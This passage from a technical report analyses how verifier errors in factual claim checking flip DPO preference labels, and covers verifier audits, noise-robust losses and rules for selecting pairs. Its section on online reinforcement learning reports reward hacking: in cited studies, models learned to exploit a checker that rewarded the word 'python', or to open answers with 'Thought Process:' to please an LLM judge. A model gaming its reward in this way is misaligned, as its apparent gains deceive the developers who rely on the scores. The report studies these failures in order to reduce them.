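| Llama 7B with passages and the second check | 41.1% | 0.75 | 0.16 | 58.7% | 0.79 | 0.30 |

When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it accepted about five of every six unsupported claims. With retrieved passages, it made the fewest errors on individual claims, but most of those errors were wrong acceptances, so it overestimated precision. The Llama verifier with the second check estimated average precision more accurately but made more errors on individual claims. Accuracy on individual claims matters more for ranking two answers. FLAME labeled its pairs with the same Llama model, without the second check.

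These tests used claims that people had already corrected, so they don't measure extraction errors. The human labels are also imperfect. Two annotators labeled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Most disagreements concerned debatable claims, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of the article about him calls him one, but metal detectors already existed when he patented his.

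Wei and colleagues, who designed SAFE, compared it with the same human labels. Its verdicts matched them on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the team rechecked 100 of the disagreements, it judged SAFE right in 76. The annotators had used Wikipedia and SAFE had used Google, so some disagreements came from different evidence rather than from misreading it. The recheck covered only disagreements, so it can't reveal mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared. Song and colleagues object that SAFE was tested only on biographies, while its users apply it to 38 topics.

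### VeriScore's verifiers and Factcheck-Bench

Song and colleagues tested four models as verifiers for VeriScore on their 320 labeled claims, and published separate F1 scores for the 176 supported claims and the 144 others. These scores determine how many supported claims each model rejected and how many of the others it accepted.

| Verifier | Verdicts offered | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | two | 0.91 | 0.33 |
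| Mixtral 8x22B | two | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | two | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | two | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | three | 0.96 | 0.40 |

These verifiers rarely rejected a supported claim, but they accepted between a third and a half of the claims that people had judged contradicted or inconclusive. Adding "inconclusive" to the prompt as a separate verdict, and then merging it with "contradicted", helped GPT-4o but made the other three models worse.

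Wang and colleagues let their annotators search by hand, so their labels more closely reflect whether a claim is true. For each verifier, their paper gives the share of true claims it accepted (a) and the share of false claims it rejected (1 − b).

| Verifier | Evidence | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Llama 7B | web | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.40 |
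| GPT-3.5 | web | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity.ai | web | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | web | 0.71 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 caught the most false claims, but only 52% of the claims it rejected were false. For both models tested with both sources, *a* was higher with the web than with Wikipedia, probably because these questions went well beyond what Wikipedia covers.

The benchmark is harder than ordinary chatbot output. Many of its prompts came from users' reports of ChatGPT mistakes and from the team's own search for difficult questions. The other 55 answers were included because an automatic verifier had supported less than a fifth of their claims. That selection favors answers with many true claims that such verifiers wrongly reject, so it probably lowers a. These models are all at least two generations old, and a current model may be much better at reading evidence. The tests still matter for interpreting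 FactTune and FLAME, whose labels came from verifiers of that time.

### How well FLAME's verifier ranks answers

DPO depends more on the responses being ranked in the correct order than on their scores being correct. Lin and colleagues tested the order directly when they compared five retrieved passages with ten, and they tested other verifiers the same way.

They measured agreement with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the number of answer pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau averages 0 for random rankings. If people find 1, 3 and 6 errors in three answers and a verifier finds 2, 5 and 4, both rank the first answer best but order the other two differently, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

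| Verifier, reading ten passages | Unit checked | Tau | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | atomic claims | 0.34 | 67% |
| Lin and colleagues' own fine-tuned Llama-2 70B | atomic claims | 0.31 | 66% |
| Llama 7B | whole sentences | 0.25 | 63% |

The last column is (1 + tau)/2, which ignores ties, so a coin flip would get 50%. Lin and colleagues chose the first verifier, which was the smaller model but the one fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks. The gap between 0.34 and 0.31 could be chance. Splitting answers into claims made a larger difference.

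This test compares answers to different prompts, whereas a factuality pair contains two answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts can vary widely in length and difficulty, and a long answer tends to have more errors no matter who counts them. That should make these answers easier to rank than several answers of similar length to the same prompt. However, developers usually train on the best and worst of several answers, which are easier to tell apart than a random pair.

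### The October 2026 audit

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore's verdicts on much more recent output. They drew 300 claims, 50 each from the untrained Llama-3.1 8B and its five tuned versions. Two hundred claims came from biographies and 100 from answers to general factual instructions. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims and rejected the other half, and the researchers balanced relevant and irrelevant claims within each half. Each claim came from a different answer.

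Two of the researchers labeled the claims independently without seeing the verifier's verdicts. They saw the prompt, the claim, the sentence it came from and up to ten web search results. A claim counted as supported only if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and places. For comparison with VeriScore, they counted "cannot tell" as unsupported.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the 261 claims they both labeled. VeriScore matched one of them on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, about as often as they matched each other. On the 203 claims where the annotators agreed, VeriScore matched their label 84% of the time. Among these claims, it was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

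The last two figures are not a and b. They start from the verdict and give the chance that it is right, whereas a and b start from the claim. Converting them requires the share of claims that the verifier accepts in ordinary use. Call that share s, the share of acceptances that are right u, and the share of rejections that are right v. The precision that people would have found is then

$$P_h = s\,u + (1-s)(1-v)$$

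and the two rates are

$$a = \frac{s\,u}{P_h}, \qquad b = \frac{s\,(1-u)}{1-P_h}$$

For the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore's average precision was 0.351. With s = 0.351, 10,000 claims divide as follows:

| | People find support | People find no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 3,405 | 105 | 3,510 |
| VeriScore rejects | 2,272 | 4,218 | 6,490 |
| Total | 5,677 | 4,323 | 10,000 |

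So a is 3,405/5,677, or about 0.60, and b is 105/4,323, or about 0.02. The human-judged precision is about 0.57, well above the measured 0.351. By this estimate, the verifier accepts only about 2% of unsupported claims but misses about 40% of supported ones.

The figure for a is sensitive to s. The value 0.351 is the mean of the answers' precisions, so an answer with three claims counts as much as one with forty. Pooling all claims gives an average of 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 per answer, or s = 0.435. This pooled value is better suited to rates for single claims, and it gives a of about 0.68, b of about 0.03 and a human-judged precision of about 0.62.

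The 65% is also uncertain because the sample is small. The published percentages imply that only about 80 of the 203 agreed claims were rejected, so the true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 75%. At s = 0.351, a would then be between about 0.53 and 0.68.

The audit's design limits the result in other ways:

- The sample pools six models and two kinds of prompt, and half its claims are irrelevant to the prompt. One of the models wrote mostly one-sentence or one-word answers. The conversion corrects for the balance between accepted and rejected claims, but it assumes that the 97% and 65% also hold for the untrained model's biographies.
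- The consensus leaves out the hard cases. About 120 of the 150 accepted claims remained, compared with about 80 of the 150 rejected ones, so the excluded claims were mostly rejections. How those would divide if a third person settled them is unknown.
- The annotators could use only the retrieved evidence. If the search missed a true claim, they counted the rejection as correct. The 0.60 therefore mainly measures reading, and the share of true claims that the whole pipeline accepts is probably lower.

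The audit found the opposite pattern from the test by Song and colleagues, whose best GPT-4o setup was right on 75% of the claims it accepted and 93% of those it rejected. The two studies used different claims and annotators, and perhaps different verifier models, and neither shows which difference matters most. A developer therefore can't rely on an earlier study to tell whether a verifier is strict or lenient.

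The error rates also change with the evidence. Amatya and colleagues had the annotators judge the Wikipedia passages separately. On the 142 claims where the annotators agreed, the verifier was right on 76% of acceptances and 78% of rejections. The same conversion puts a at only about 0.36 to 0.46 and b at about 0.05 to 0.07, though these estimates are rougher because the sample was balanced on the web verdicts.

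### Auditing a verifier before labeling

An audit should use the developer's own prompts, extractor, source and verifier, since changing any of them can change a and b. About 300 claims are enough to find serious problems. An audit of that size would cost about $2,250 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for their Japanese benchmark.

1. Run the pipeline on answers to about 150 of the planned prompts. Save each claim with its sentence, passages, verdict and the verifier's exact version. Record the share of claims accepted, which is s.
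2. Draw 100 accepted and 200 rejected claims at random, with no more than two from one answer. Rejections need more labels because they are less predictable. If 65% of them are right, 200 claims pin that share down to within about seven points, and 100 only to within about nine. If 97% of acceptances are right, 100 claims give about three points either way. Two very different kinds of prompt, such as biographies and medical questions, need separate samples.
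3. Have two people label each claim from the saved passages alone, without seeing the verdict. They choose between supported, contradicted and unsettled, and they flag namesakes and items that are not claims. Record how often they agree, then have a third person settle the disagreements instead of dropping those claims.
4. Have the annotators search freely and record whether each claim is true. Keep these labels apart from the first set, because comparing the two reveals the cause of an error. If the passages support a claim that the verifier rejected, it misread them. If the passages are silent and the wider search confirms the claim, retrieval failed.
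5. Test for memory by running the accepted claims again with passages from an unrelated prompt. Any claim that the verifier still accepts did not depend on the evidence.
6. Calculate u and v from the second set of labels, leaving out claims that nobody could settle, and convert them to a and b with the formulas above. Report how many claims were left out.
7. Compare the error rates for the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, since errors that favor one of the two can reverse a pair's label. With 300 claims, only a large difference will be visible.
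8. Run the verifier twice on the same claims and passages and count the verdicts that change. Keep the labeled claims, so that a new model or prompt can take the same test before it replaces the old one.

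## How claim errors become wrong pair labels

Because DPO uses only the order of the two scores, a verifier can misjudge many claims and still produce a correct pair. If the less accurate answer scores higher, it is labeled as preferred, and the pair is flipped. The verifier's error rates, a and b, are enough for a first estimate of how often this happens.

### From single verdicts to the wrong order

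Take an answer with T claims, of which a share p is true, and a verifier whose errors on different claims are independent. Rearranging the formula for its average measured precision, $ap + b(1-p)$, gives

$$b + (a-b)\,p$$

The b term raises every answer's score equally, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, leaving the true difference in precision multiplied by a − b. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and T = 25. If 20 of the 25 claims are true, the verifier accepts on average 18 true claims and one false claim, for a score of 0.76. An answer with a true precision of 0.7 averages 0.69, so a true difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.07 in the average scores.

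The scores also scatter around these averages. Each verdict on a true claim is a random draw with variance a(1 − a), and each verdict on a false claim has variance b(1 − b). Adding these up over the answer's claims and dividing by T² gives the variance of the score:

$$\frac{p\,a(1-a) + (1-p)\,b(1-b)}{T}$$

This formula holds the number of true claims fixed, because the answer is already written and only the verdicts can vary. In the example, the variances are 0.00416 and 0.00444. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.093. The better answer leads by 0.07 on average, which is 0.75 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution the worse answer scores higher in about 23% of cases. When the true precisions are 0.8 and 0.5, the average lead is 0.21, or 2.2 standard deviations, and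 the worse answer scores higher in about 1.4% of cases.

The normal distribution doesn't account for ties, which are common because scores move in steps of 1/25. About 13% of comparisons between the 0.8 and 0.7 answers are ties, 17% are wrong and 70% are right. The 23% counts half of the ties as errors.

| Verifier | a | b | a − b | Wrong order, 0.8 against 0.7 | Wrong order, 0.8 against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
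| The example above | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 23% | 1.4% |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 32% | 6% |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 23% | 2.4% |

The strict verifier has the error rates that the October 2026 audit implied for VeriScore on biographies, and the lenient one has rates close to those that Song and colleagues' labels implied for GPT-4o. Both shrink the true difference by the same factor, but the strict verifier mislabels more pairs because its verdicts on true claims are close to coin flips, and most claims in these answers are true. When answers are mostly false, such as a pair in which 0.3 and 0.2 of the claims are true, the lenient verifier mislabels more. Developers should therefore worry more about b when labeling answers about obscure subjects, where models get most claims wrong, and more about a when the subjects are well known.

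Longer answers are easier to rank correctly. For the verifier in the first row, the 23% rate of wrong pair labels falls to 14% with 50 claims per answer and rises to about a third with 8.

These figures are for two answers whose true precision is known. To estimate the share of flipped pairs in a whole dataset, suppose again that each of 25 claims is true with probability 0.7, and that the developer keeps every pair with unequal scores, as Tian and colleagues did. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, about 17% of the pairs would be flipped. In another 12%, the two answers would actually be equally accurate. With the strict verifier, about 24% would be flipped. Requiring a minimum margin between the scores removes many of these pairs.

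### Errors that are not independent

In practice, errors are often correlated, and some correlations make wrong pair labels less likely. If the verifier makes the same mistake on a claim that both answers contain, the mistake cancels out, as a shared extraction error does. Suppose the 0.8 and 0.7 answers share 15 of their 25 claims and the verifier gives each shared claim the same verdict both times. Then only the ten remaining claims in each answer can change the order, and the wrong answer wins in about 12% of cases instead of 23%.

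Verifier errors that depend on a feature of the answer do not average out over many claims. Suppose one biography of Ellquist sticks to general statements and has a true precision of 0.7, while another gives names, dates and places and has a true precision of 0.8. The verifier accepts 95% of the true claims in the general biography, because supporting text is easy to find, but only 60% of those in the detailed one. If it accepts 20% of the false claims in both (b = 0.2), the average scores are 0.725 and 0.52. With 25 claims each, the less accurate biography is labeled as better about 97% of the time, and with 100 claims this happens almost always. Adding claims reduces random error, which makes the systematic error more certain to decide the label.

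Over thousands of prompts, random errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel. If the verifier favors general statements, its errors push the same way, and DPO teaches the model to be vague. Length, confident wording and the obscurity of the subject can also bias the labels if they change a or b.

Pairs from the same prompt also share their errors. With ten answers, each answer appears in nine of the 45 pairs. If the verifier gives the second-best answer the lowest score, it flips eight pairs at once. An error on a single claim can also affect many pairs. If six of the ten answers contain a true statement that the verifier always rejects, the mistake lowers one answer's score in each of the 24 pairs that match one of those six with one of the other four. The roughly 13,000 biography pairs in FactTune came from only 2,880 answers, so they contain much less independent evidence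 than 13,000 unrelated pairs would.

### What flipped labels do to DPO

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) give the most direct test of noisy scores in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a small T5 model (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. They treated scores from a larger model, trained on human preferences, as the truth. They then corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, flipping them more often when the two scores were close, and adding normally distributed noise to each score before comparing them. The third method most closely matches a noisy precision score.

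All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same flip rate. When fewer than 30% of pairs were flipped, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of pairs flipped, but not with 50%, where the labels carry no information. By these results, DPO would still improve the model at the 17% to 24% flip rate estimated above, but by less than it would with clean labels.

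A noisy verifier flips labels mostly in pairs with nearly equal answers, but these flips may still be harmful. Gao and colleagues found that flips from noisy scores, which also occur mostly in close pairs, were no less harmful than random flips at the same rate.

Other experiments found different amounts of damage from flipped labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* flipped labels at random. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead made the flips depend on features of the pair, such as answer length, and tested a one-billion-parameter model on two public preference datasets. The table shows the results for plain DPO in each case.

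| Experiment | Measure | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) | correct ranking of test pairs | 63.6% (none) | 55.2% (40% flipped) |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) | win rate against PaLM 2-L | 83.0% (10% flipped) | 79.6% (30% flipped) |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | correct ranking of test pairs | 68.2% (none) | 51.9% (40% flipped) |
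| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | win rate against the starting model | 67.0% (none) | 64.4% (40% flipped) |
| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden | win rate against the starting model | 87.0% (none) | 26.9% (40% flipped) |

On UltraFeedback, the model's ability to rank answers fell almost to chance, while its own answers barely got worse. On HH_Golden, flipping the labels on 10% of the pairs cut the win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%. Xu and colleagues link this drop to the distinct distributions of the chosen and rejected answers in HH_Golden, which let DPO overfit to the pattern that separates them. Pairs from a single model largely avoid this problem. None of these experiments measured factual accuracy, so they show a range of possible outcomes but don't predict how wrong labels would affect it.

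### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several variants of DPO build the possibility of a flip into the loss. Let ε be the probability that a label is flipped, $L$ the ordinary DPO loss for a pair and $L'$ the loss with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, mixes the two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,L'$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that this mixture is biased and subtract the second term instead. Their loss, rDPO, is

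$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A correct label gives this expression, and a flipped label gives the same expression with $L$ and $L'$ swapped. Averaging the two with weights 1 − ε and ε cancels every $L'$ term and leaves exactly $L$, the loss on clean data. The estimate is noisier, however, so in their analysis rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 2.3 times as many at 17% flips and 3.7 times at 24%.

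Xu and colleagues give each pair its own ε, estimated during training from features such as the answers' lengths. If $g$ is the model's current probability that the chosen answer is the better one (the logistic value in the DPO loss), their loss is

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(1-g)\big)$$

The losses differ most on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. The table gives each pair's weight in the update when ε = 0.2.

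| Loss | Model mildly agrees with the label (g = 0.62) | Model strongly disagrees (g = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| rDPO | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | 0.25 | 0.21 |

DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs where the model's preference contradicts the label, which helps if the label is correct and does harm if it is wrong. The rDPO loss updates the model even more strongly on these pairs and depends on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. Xu and colleagues' loss gives these pairs little weight.

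Each loss does well in its own paper. After flipping 40% of the labels at random, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. Xu and colleagues instead flipped 40% of the UltraFeedback labels according to features of the pair. rDPO then ranked only 47.7% of the test pairs correctly, worse than plain DPO, while their own loss, which they had designed for this kind of noise, reached 70.8%.

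The newest of these methods, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), drops the fixed rate and compares how far the model's preference on a pair has moved with the average movement on other pairs. Depending on the result, the loss mostly reinforces the label, reverses it or treats the answers as tied. On 80 test prompts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with 30% flipped labels beat a DPO model trained on clean labels 61.9% of the time, compared with 26.9% for rDPO. Some of that advantage is unrelated to noise, since the method won 66.9% of the time with no flips added. The tie option is relevant to factuality pairs because many contain two equally accurate answers. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with equal-scoring ones, the method's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 points to 18.5.

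They warn that the signal can mislead when the model and its reference copy share systematic errors. Factual training is likely to produce such shared errors. If a model assigns high probability to the false claim that Ellquist described 40 species of moss, a correct label against that claim looks flipped, and the loss may reverse it.

A developer who has audited the verifier can get a better estimate of ε from the audit than from the model itself. After assuming how widely true precision varies, the developer can calculate a pair's flip probability from a, b, the number of claims and the gap between the scores. These estimates could be used directly in Xu and colleagues' loss, although none of these papers tried this. They would miss systematic errors unless the developer measured a and b separately for different kinds of answers.

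### Wrong rewards in online reinforcement learning

The factor a − b also appears in the theory of online reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, considers a reward of 1 or 0 for a whole answer. If errors in the reward depend only on whether the answer is correct, the training signal is multiplied by one minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, which is a − b for whole answers. Learning slows as this factor shrinks, stops when it reaches zero and goes backward when it is negative. GRPO also rescales the rewards, which adds another factor.

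Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% without flips, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections at equal a − b. When ranking fixed answers, however, which error does more harm depends on how many claims are true.

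Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic task, accuracy was 85.6% with clean rewards but 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". When a language model was the judge, a trained model began 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

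DPO on a fixed set of pairs limits this problem because the model cannot find new weaknesses in the verifier during training, though it can still learn any bias already in the pairs. Online training also changes the answers the verifier must judge, so an audit of the starting model can go out of date. In one test outside training, a verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing them got stronger, so b rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

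A verifier can also read a source correctly and still give the wrong reward because the source itself is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this problem using wrong reference answers in mathematics. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong references came within 5% of one trained on correct references. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" references were usable or correct. After they removed these, training on wrong references gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones on several mathematics tests. Five improved training algorithms did no better than plain GRPO when half the references were wrong.

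The result also held for natural human errors. In a set of 600 database questions, 62% of the human-written reference queries needed correction. Training on the uncorrected set lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to with the tolerance for random flips, because the wrong references in the mathematics experiment were a model's own mistakes and so rewarded the trained model for errors it already tended to make. Average reward during training was 149% higher on the noisy data than on the clean data. Web search could create the same problem in factuality tuning. If a popular misconception appears on many pages, the model has probably learned it from them, and the verifier will find support for it there.

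### How far this carries over to factual claims

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from a few models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, of which 44 used Qwen. Three differences make it risky to apply the numbers to factuality tuning. A mathematics reward usually depends on one check, while measured precision averages many verdicts, so a single random mistake affects precision less. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and language model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but claim verifiers can do either, depending on the setup. Claim errors are also more likely to be systematic, because evidence is scarcer for obscure subjects. This last difference suggests that verifier errors may harm factuality tuning more than the random-flip results imply.

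In the nearest test outside mathematics, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with online reinforcement learning on medical, legal and financial questions. They used different language models as verifiers to judge whether each answer met a list of criteria. Three frontier models served as the reference, both for measuring each verifier's agreement and for scoring the trained models.

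A verifier's agreement score (F1) only partly predicted how well the trained model did. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and gave one of the best trained models. Qwen3 8B, judging its own answers, had about the same F1 but left the model worse than before training. A verifier with an F1 of 0.54 still improved the 8-billion-parameter model but harmed the smallest one. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, and they did not identify which errors caused the failures. Still, the opposite results from two verifiers with similar F1 fit the survey's conclusion that the kind of error matters.

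No published study of factuality tuning appears to have varied only the verifier's error rate. The effect of that error rate matters in practice because some methods use small verifiers when large ones cost too much. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists four such methods, including FactTune and FLAME. Chen, Asai and colleagues blame verifier noise for part of the instability they saw with the VeriScore reward, but they did not compare verifiers, since they used Qwen3-32B for both that reward and Binary RAR. The VERI-DPO study compared its verifier's pairs with random pairs, which tests whether the verdicts help but not how accurate they must be.

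The missing experiment would need little new verification. A developer could label one set of sampled answers with the best verifier available, then change the stored verdicts at chosen rates, rebuild the pairs and train a model on each version. One series would change verdicts at random, and a second would change the same number, but only on claims about obscure subjects or in long answers. If the second series produced much worse models at the same a − b, developers would know to audit their verifier for bias before paying for a more accurate one.

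## Turning scores into pairs and setting the margin

Random verifier errors flip labels mostly between answers with close scores, so a developer can avoid many flipped pairs by choosing which pairs to train on. Suppose a model writes ten biographies of Ragna Ellquist with 25 claims each, and the verifier's verdicts give them these precision scores:

0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.56

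### From ten scores to pairs

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the rules in use keep very different numbers of them.

| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Every pair with unequal scores | 43 |
| Every pair at least 0.2 apart | 8 |
| Best answer against worst | 1 (0.88 over 0.56) |
| Widest gap, if it exceeds 0.1 | 1 (the same pair) |

Tian and colleagues kept every pair except ties. Under that rule, the answer that scored 0.76 is preferred in five pairs and rejected in four. A pair whose answers differ by one claim counts as much as a pair whose answers differ by eight.

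In FLAME's main method, Lin and colleagues paired the best of four answers with the worst and set no minimum gap, so a prompt whose answers scored 0.76, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.72 would still produce a pair. They also tested a variant that kept every pair whose scores differed by at least 0.2. Applied to the ten biographies, that variant produces eight pairs, and the 0.56 answer is the rejected one in five of them, so most of what the prompt contributes depends on the verdicts on that answer.

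The 0.2 rule is also easy to program wrongly. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.88 − 0.68, 0.84 − 0.64 and 0.76 − 0.56 all come out slightly below 0.2, so a program that compares the decimals directly would keep five pairs instead of eight. Comparing counts of supported claims avoids this when the answers have the same number of claims.

The widest-gap rule comes from Chen and colleagues, who also required answers of similar length. If the 0.88 and 0.56 answers differed too much in length, they would use the next widest pair, 0.84 over 0.56. They dropped prompts with no suitable pair, about 300 of their 4,000.

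Lin and colleagues also compared how helpful the two answers were. The model they were tuning rated each answer three times from 1 to 5, and they discarded the pair if the average ratings differed by more than 0.5. If the ratings are whole numbers, the averages can differ only by multiples of a third, so a pair is kept only when the difference is a third or less. Without such a filter, a pair can teach the model to be less helpful when the more accurate answer is the less helpful one.

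A rule that only requires a minimum score gap also ignores how good the preferred answer is. Answers scoring 0.45 and 0.25 pass a threshold of 0.2, so DPO will make the first more probable even though most of its claims lack support. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* avoids this by limiting the number of contradicted claims in the preferred answer.

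### Labeling single answers

A developer can also label each answer on its own. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method related to DPO that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label per answer. Its loss raises the probability of desirable answers relative to the reference model and lowers that of undesirable ones.

Huang and Chen called an answer desirable if its F1@100, which combines precision with the number of claims up to 100, exceeded 0.75. About half the answers met this cutoff. After one round of training, the model's F1@100 was 77.1 with this cutoff, 74.3 with a cutoff of 0.65, and 73.7 with 0.85. They conclude that balanced labels work better, though the differences are small.

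Amatya and colleagues describe the cutoff as the model's own mean score. The ten biographies' precision scores average 0.74, so either cutoff labels the top five desirable and the bottom five undesirable. The two rules can give different labels as the model improves. Huang and Chen trained for three rounds, sampling and labeling new answers each time, and their two-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 61.7 to 86.5. With that kind of improvement, a fixed cutoff would label more and more answers desirable, while a cutoff at the current mean would keep the labels roughly balanced.

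Either cutoff is the same for every prompt, so it compares answers to different prompts. If the model's biographies of a minor botanist score between 0.2 and 0.5, all of them are labeled undesirable, and training makes them less probable without showing the model a better one. A pair always includes a preferred answer. A separate cutoff for each prompt, set at the mean score of its own answers, would bring back the comparison between answers to the same prompt.

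Huang and Chen labeled each sentence as well as each whole answer, calling a sentence desirable only if the verifier marked all its claims as supported. Without the sentence labels, the one-round score fell from 77.1 to 73.1. DPO can't use such labels directly because it needs two responses to the same prompt.

The method also depends on data unrelated to factuality. Huang and Chen mixed in general preference data, and without it their model overfitted and repeated itself. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the Gemma model without such data, its F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1.

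### FLAME's comparison of pair rules

Lin and colleagues trained three Llama-2 70B models, each on a different set of factuality pairs. The third set used the helpfulness rating plus five times the precision as its score, so 0.2 of precision counted as much as one helpfulness point. The win rates come from AlpacaEval and compare each model with a baseline trained without factuality pairs. The baseline had a biography FActScore of 42.3.

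| Pairs | Number | Biography FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst by precision | 3,315 | 44.9 | 51.7% |
| Every pair at least 0.2 apart in precision | 5,126 | 45.0 | 50.7% |
| Best against worst by the combined score | 6,340 | 45.1 | 50.1% |

All three sets raised the score by nearly three points, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the exact rule. The comparison can't show which threshold is best, because only the second set had one. That set also allowed several pairs per prompt, so the effect of its threshold can't be isolated. Each rule had a single training run, and a difference of 0.1 points on 183 biographies is well within chance.

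Having more pairs did not lengthen training either, since every run lasted 500 steps with 64 pairs per step. Lin and colleagues mixed the factuality pairs with 18,454 instruction-following pairs. If each kind made up half of the pairs used, each pair in the set of 3,315 was used about 4.8 times and each pair in the set of 6,340 about 2.5 times.

The table suggests that the helpfulness filter removed many prompts. The third set had no such filter and at most one pair per prompt, so it came from at least 6,340 prompts. If the first set started from the same prompts, the filter and ties together removed nearly half of them.

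Outside factuality, the choice of pairs can matter much more. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares models trained with DPO on 4,000 pairs each, using the same starting model, prompts and training settings. On a measure based on 16 draws, training on pairs ranked by one rule gave a score of 0.758, and training on pairs ranked by another gave 0.596. Pairs built with a setting chosen because it was good at picking the single best answer gave only 0.571. A developer therefore can't assume that a score that is good at finding the best answer will also produce the best pairs.

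### Choosing a threshold

A developer can use a verifier audit to calculate how wide a gap has to be. The calculation uses the share of claims that the verifier accepts (s), the share of acceptances that are right (u) and the share of rejections that are right (v). An accepted claim is true with probability u and a rejected one with probability 1 − v. Each additional accepted claim therefore raises the expected number of true claims by u + v − 1, and a measured gap of g corresponds to an average true gap of (u + v − 1)g.

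The true gap varies around that average. Each claim adds an uncertainty of

$$h = s\,u(1-u) + (1-s)\,v(1-v)$$

and for two answers with T claims each, the standard deviation of the true gap is $\sqrt{2h/T}$. The threshold is the measured gap at which the average true gap is z standard deviations above zero:

$$g = \frac{z}{u+v-1}\sqrt{\frac{2h}{T}}$$

A pair exactly at the threshold has about a 10% chance of a wrong label with z = 1.28 and about a 5% chance with z = 1.64, counting half of the ties in accuracy as wrong.

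If the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and 70% of the claims in the answers are true, then s = 0.69, u = 0.913, v = 0.774 and h = 0.109. The table gives the resulting thresholds for z = 1.28, along with thresholds for VeriScore based on the audit by Amatya and colleagues (s = 0.351, u = 0.97, v = 0.65).

| Claims per answer | Threshold, example verifier | Threshold, VeriScore on biographies |
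|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

For most answer lengths, both columns are above the minimum gap of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues required. Their rule is safer than this comparison suggests, because the widest gap among ten answers is usually far above 0.1.

In practice, the calculation takes these steps:

1. Take s, u and v from the audit. If only the true-support rate a, the false-support rate b and the share p of true claims are known, then s = ap + b(1 − p), u = ap/s and v = (1 − b)(1 − p)/(1 − s).
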